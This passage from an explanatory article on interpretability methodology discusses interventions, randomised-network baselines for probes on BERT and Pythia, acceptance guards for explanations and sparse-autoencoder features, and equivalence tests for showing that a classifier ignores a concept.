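Researchers can also intervene on the training data. In *ICON decomposition*, a network used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binged. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. A network trained on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reached only 53.3%, so about two thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing seems to have come from the correlation with sex. This supports ICON's result, but because retraining produces a different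 network, it does not measure how the original network's output would change if only the sex-related features of a scan changed.

Interventions inside a network can give contradictory results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with an input $X$ of 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. An analyst who switches off one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. But setting either unit to 1 changes the output whenever the input is 0. The results of the independence tests also conflict, because both global null hypotheses are false and both conditional ones are true, as with two identical concepts.

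### Comparison with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes guarding against findings like the sentiment in the random BERT by comparing a trained network with networks that have the same architecture but random weights.

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights, repeat the whole analysis and compute the statistic again. Do this $B$ times.
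3. Compute the p-value as in the conditional randomization test, from the number of random networks whose statistic is at least as high as $T$.

The null hypothesis is that the trained network's statistic comes from the same distribution as the random networks' statistics. The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each.

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing on 1,000 sentences. No layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the gap tended to grow in later layers.
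- **Parts of speech.** The probes predicted the grammatical category of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Geography.** The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For this task, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model were about 25 standard deviations above this baseline.

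The geography result shows how much a probe can find before the network has done any processing. A probe that beats random guessing there is therefore weak evidence of a learned map, but if it also beats the random layers, training contributed something. A layer that does no better than the random layers may still contain the information, as with part of speech, which is already present in the word embeddings and survives random processing.

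With only 100 random networks, no result could pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would take at least 239.

An image classifier with random weights still computes some function of the image, so its output will usually depend on the concept value for "stripes". When it does, rejecting independence is not a Type I error. But an independence test doesn't show whether training created the dependence. To find that out, the analyst would have to compare the strength of the dependence in the trained and random networks. Even if a trained layer passes this comparison, later layers may ignore the concept it encodes.

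### What acceptance guards leave undecided

An acceptance guard is a test that a proposed explanation must pass before researchers accept it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluates such guards with three rates:

- the null acceptance rate, the share of deliberately empty explanations that pass
- the positive acceptance rate, the share of explanations known to be genuine that pass
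- the consequence agreement rate, the share of accepted explanations that also pass a separate test of what they imply.

The null acceptance rate resembles a Type I error rate, but it describes only the empty explanations that the researchers thought of trying.

An explanation with no content can pass some checks. For example, a simplified model of a physical system is often required to predict its own future. A model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed this check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on all 129 under a second check, which tested whether the model preserved measurable quantities of the original system.

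A similar failure occurred with neural networks. Researchers often compare two networks using linear CKA, a similarity score that depends only on the two sets of activations. Randomly rotating the map from one network's activations to the other's made it less accurate than predicting the average, but left the CKA score unchanged. A check that accepted a map for either a good fit or a high CKA score passed 12 of 20 empty maps between language models. The researchers then changed the activations in one network, used the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and compared the effects on the two outputs. This test rejected all 20 empty maps and accepted the genuine map in all four pairs of layers.

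In the next experiment, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models and named each feature after the token that followed it unusually often. They used a guard that accepted a feature if this token was more than four times as common after the feature was active as in the text overall. The guard rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and noisy copies of real features.

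This left open whether the accepted features affected the prediction of the tokens they were named after. The researchers removed each feature's contribution from the activations and checked whether this worsened predictions of its token more than predictions elsewhere. They could evaluate 405 of the 600 selected features. They found this effect for 45% of these, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other names. A strong association is therefore useful evidence of an effect, but more than half of the accepted features had no support from this test.

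Some of those features may still have the effect. To measure how often the removal test misses such features, the researchers built directions designed to influence a chosen token. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model but only 7% in one layer of the larger model. In that layer, removing such a direction usually hurt the chosen token less than other tokens, so the researchers could not validate the test there. They also activated features where they were normally silent. This gave evidence of the effect for 65% of the 405 features. Neither intervention gave evidence for 30%.

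The 16 nulls were also easy to reject. The noisy copies kept almost none of the original features' association with their tokens. The original features made their tokens 137 to 187 times as common as usual, but the copies made them at most 1.2 times as common.

### The case for the tests

A defender of the hypothesis tests can reply that their purpose is to bound the probability of one stated error, not to measure causal effects. Under the tests' assumptions, the bound holds for any classifier. Without it, an analyst who screens hundreds of concepts can't tell how many findings to expect from chance. In some audits, such as the one for skin tone, dependence is also the quantity of interest.

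Interventions also rely on assumptions. Moving an embedding along the vector for "red" also moves it towards "triangle" if the two vectors are similar, so an effect attributed to "red" may be due to "triangle". The analyst also has to choose how far to move the embedding, and the head may never have received an embedding like the result. Editing the photograph avoids giving the head unfamiliar embeddings only if the edit looks natural, and the smudge left by an erased ruler might itself change the diagnosis. The Pythia experiments show that removing a feature and activating it can lead to different conclusions.

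The sensible order is to screen a long list of concepts with a test that controls false findings, then intervene on those that remain. This misses any concept that affects the output but fails the first test. *ICON decomposition* recommends a similar sequence, with targeted tests of the concepts it ranks highly.

### When a test does not reject

A developer who wants to show that a classifier ignores a concept such as sex can't do so with a non-significant test, because the test may have lacked power. If the true correlation between concept value and output is 0.05, for example, an ordinary test at the 0.05 level detects it about 17% of the time with 400 photographs and 94% of the time with 5,000. A test may also miss a dependence because it detects only certain kinds, such as linear ones. Some methods remove a concept such as gender from a language model's representations so that a linear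 classifier can no longer recover it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that a nonlinear classifier can still recover it easily.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as some margin $\delta$, rather than that it is zero, so rejecting it shows that the effect is smaller than $\delta$. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses this kind of test to study what language models can report about their own computation, because with more than 11,000 paired trials even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. It runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect of $+\delta$ or more and the other against an effect of $-\delta$ or less, and both must reject. The study reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of fixing one.

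The same calculation works for a concept. Suppose the partial correlation between concept and output, given the other concepts, is estimated at 0.02, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ photographs. The smallest supported margin at the 0.05 level is

$$0.02 + \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Photographs | Significantly different from zero? | Smallest supported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | no | 0.078 |
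| 5,000 | no | 0.043 |
| 20,000 | yes | 0.032 |

If the analyst had set a margin of 0.05, 800 photographs would not be enough to call the concept negligible, but 5,000 would. With 20,000, the concept would be both statistically significant and negligible. Equivalence tests also need a correction for multiple testing. For 20 concepts, a Bonferroni correction raises the smallest margin that 5,000 photographs can support to 0.060, so they would no longer be enough to call the concept negligible.

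Such a test needs a measure of effect size on a scale people can interpret. P-values, wealth and rejection times are unsuitable because they also depend on the sample size or the betting strategy. The margin should come from the application, such as the largest change in a melanoma probability that would not alter treatment. A study can instead report the smallest margin its data support, but someone still has to judge whether that margin is small enough. If the measure depends on regressions, their errors must also be small compared with the margin.

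The measure also determines what the analyst can rule out. A partial correlation near zero does not rule out effects that cancel on average. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel would include such effects, but few people could say whether an MMD of 0.01 is small. An average can also be small when an effect is large but rare. If rulers appear in 1% of photographs and raise the melanoma probability by 0.3 in each, they raise the average by only 0.003.

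To support the claim that a classifier ignores rulers, the analyst would have to set a margin for the effect of an intervention. The analyst could, for example, erase the rulers from photographs and bound the average absolute change in the output, so that increases and decreases can't cancel.
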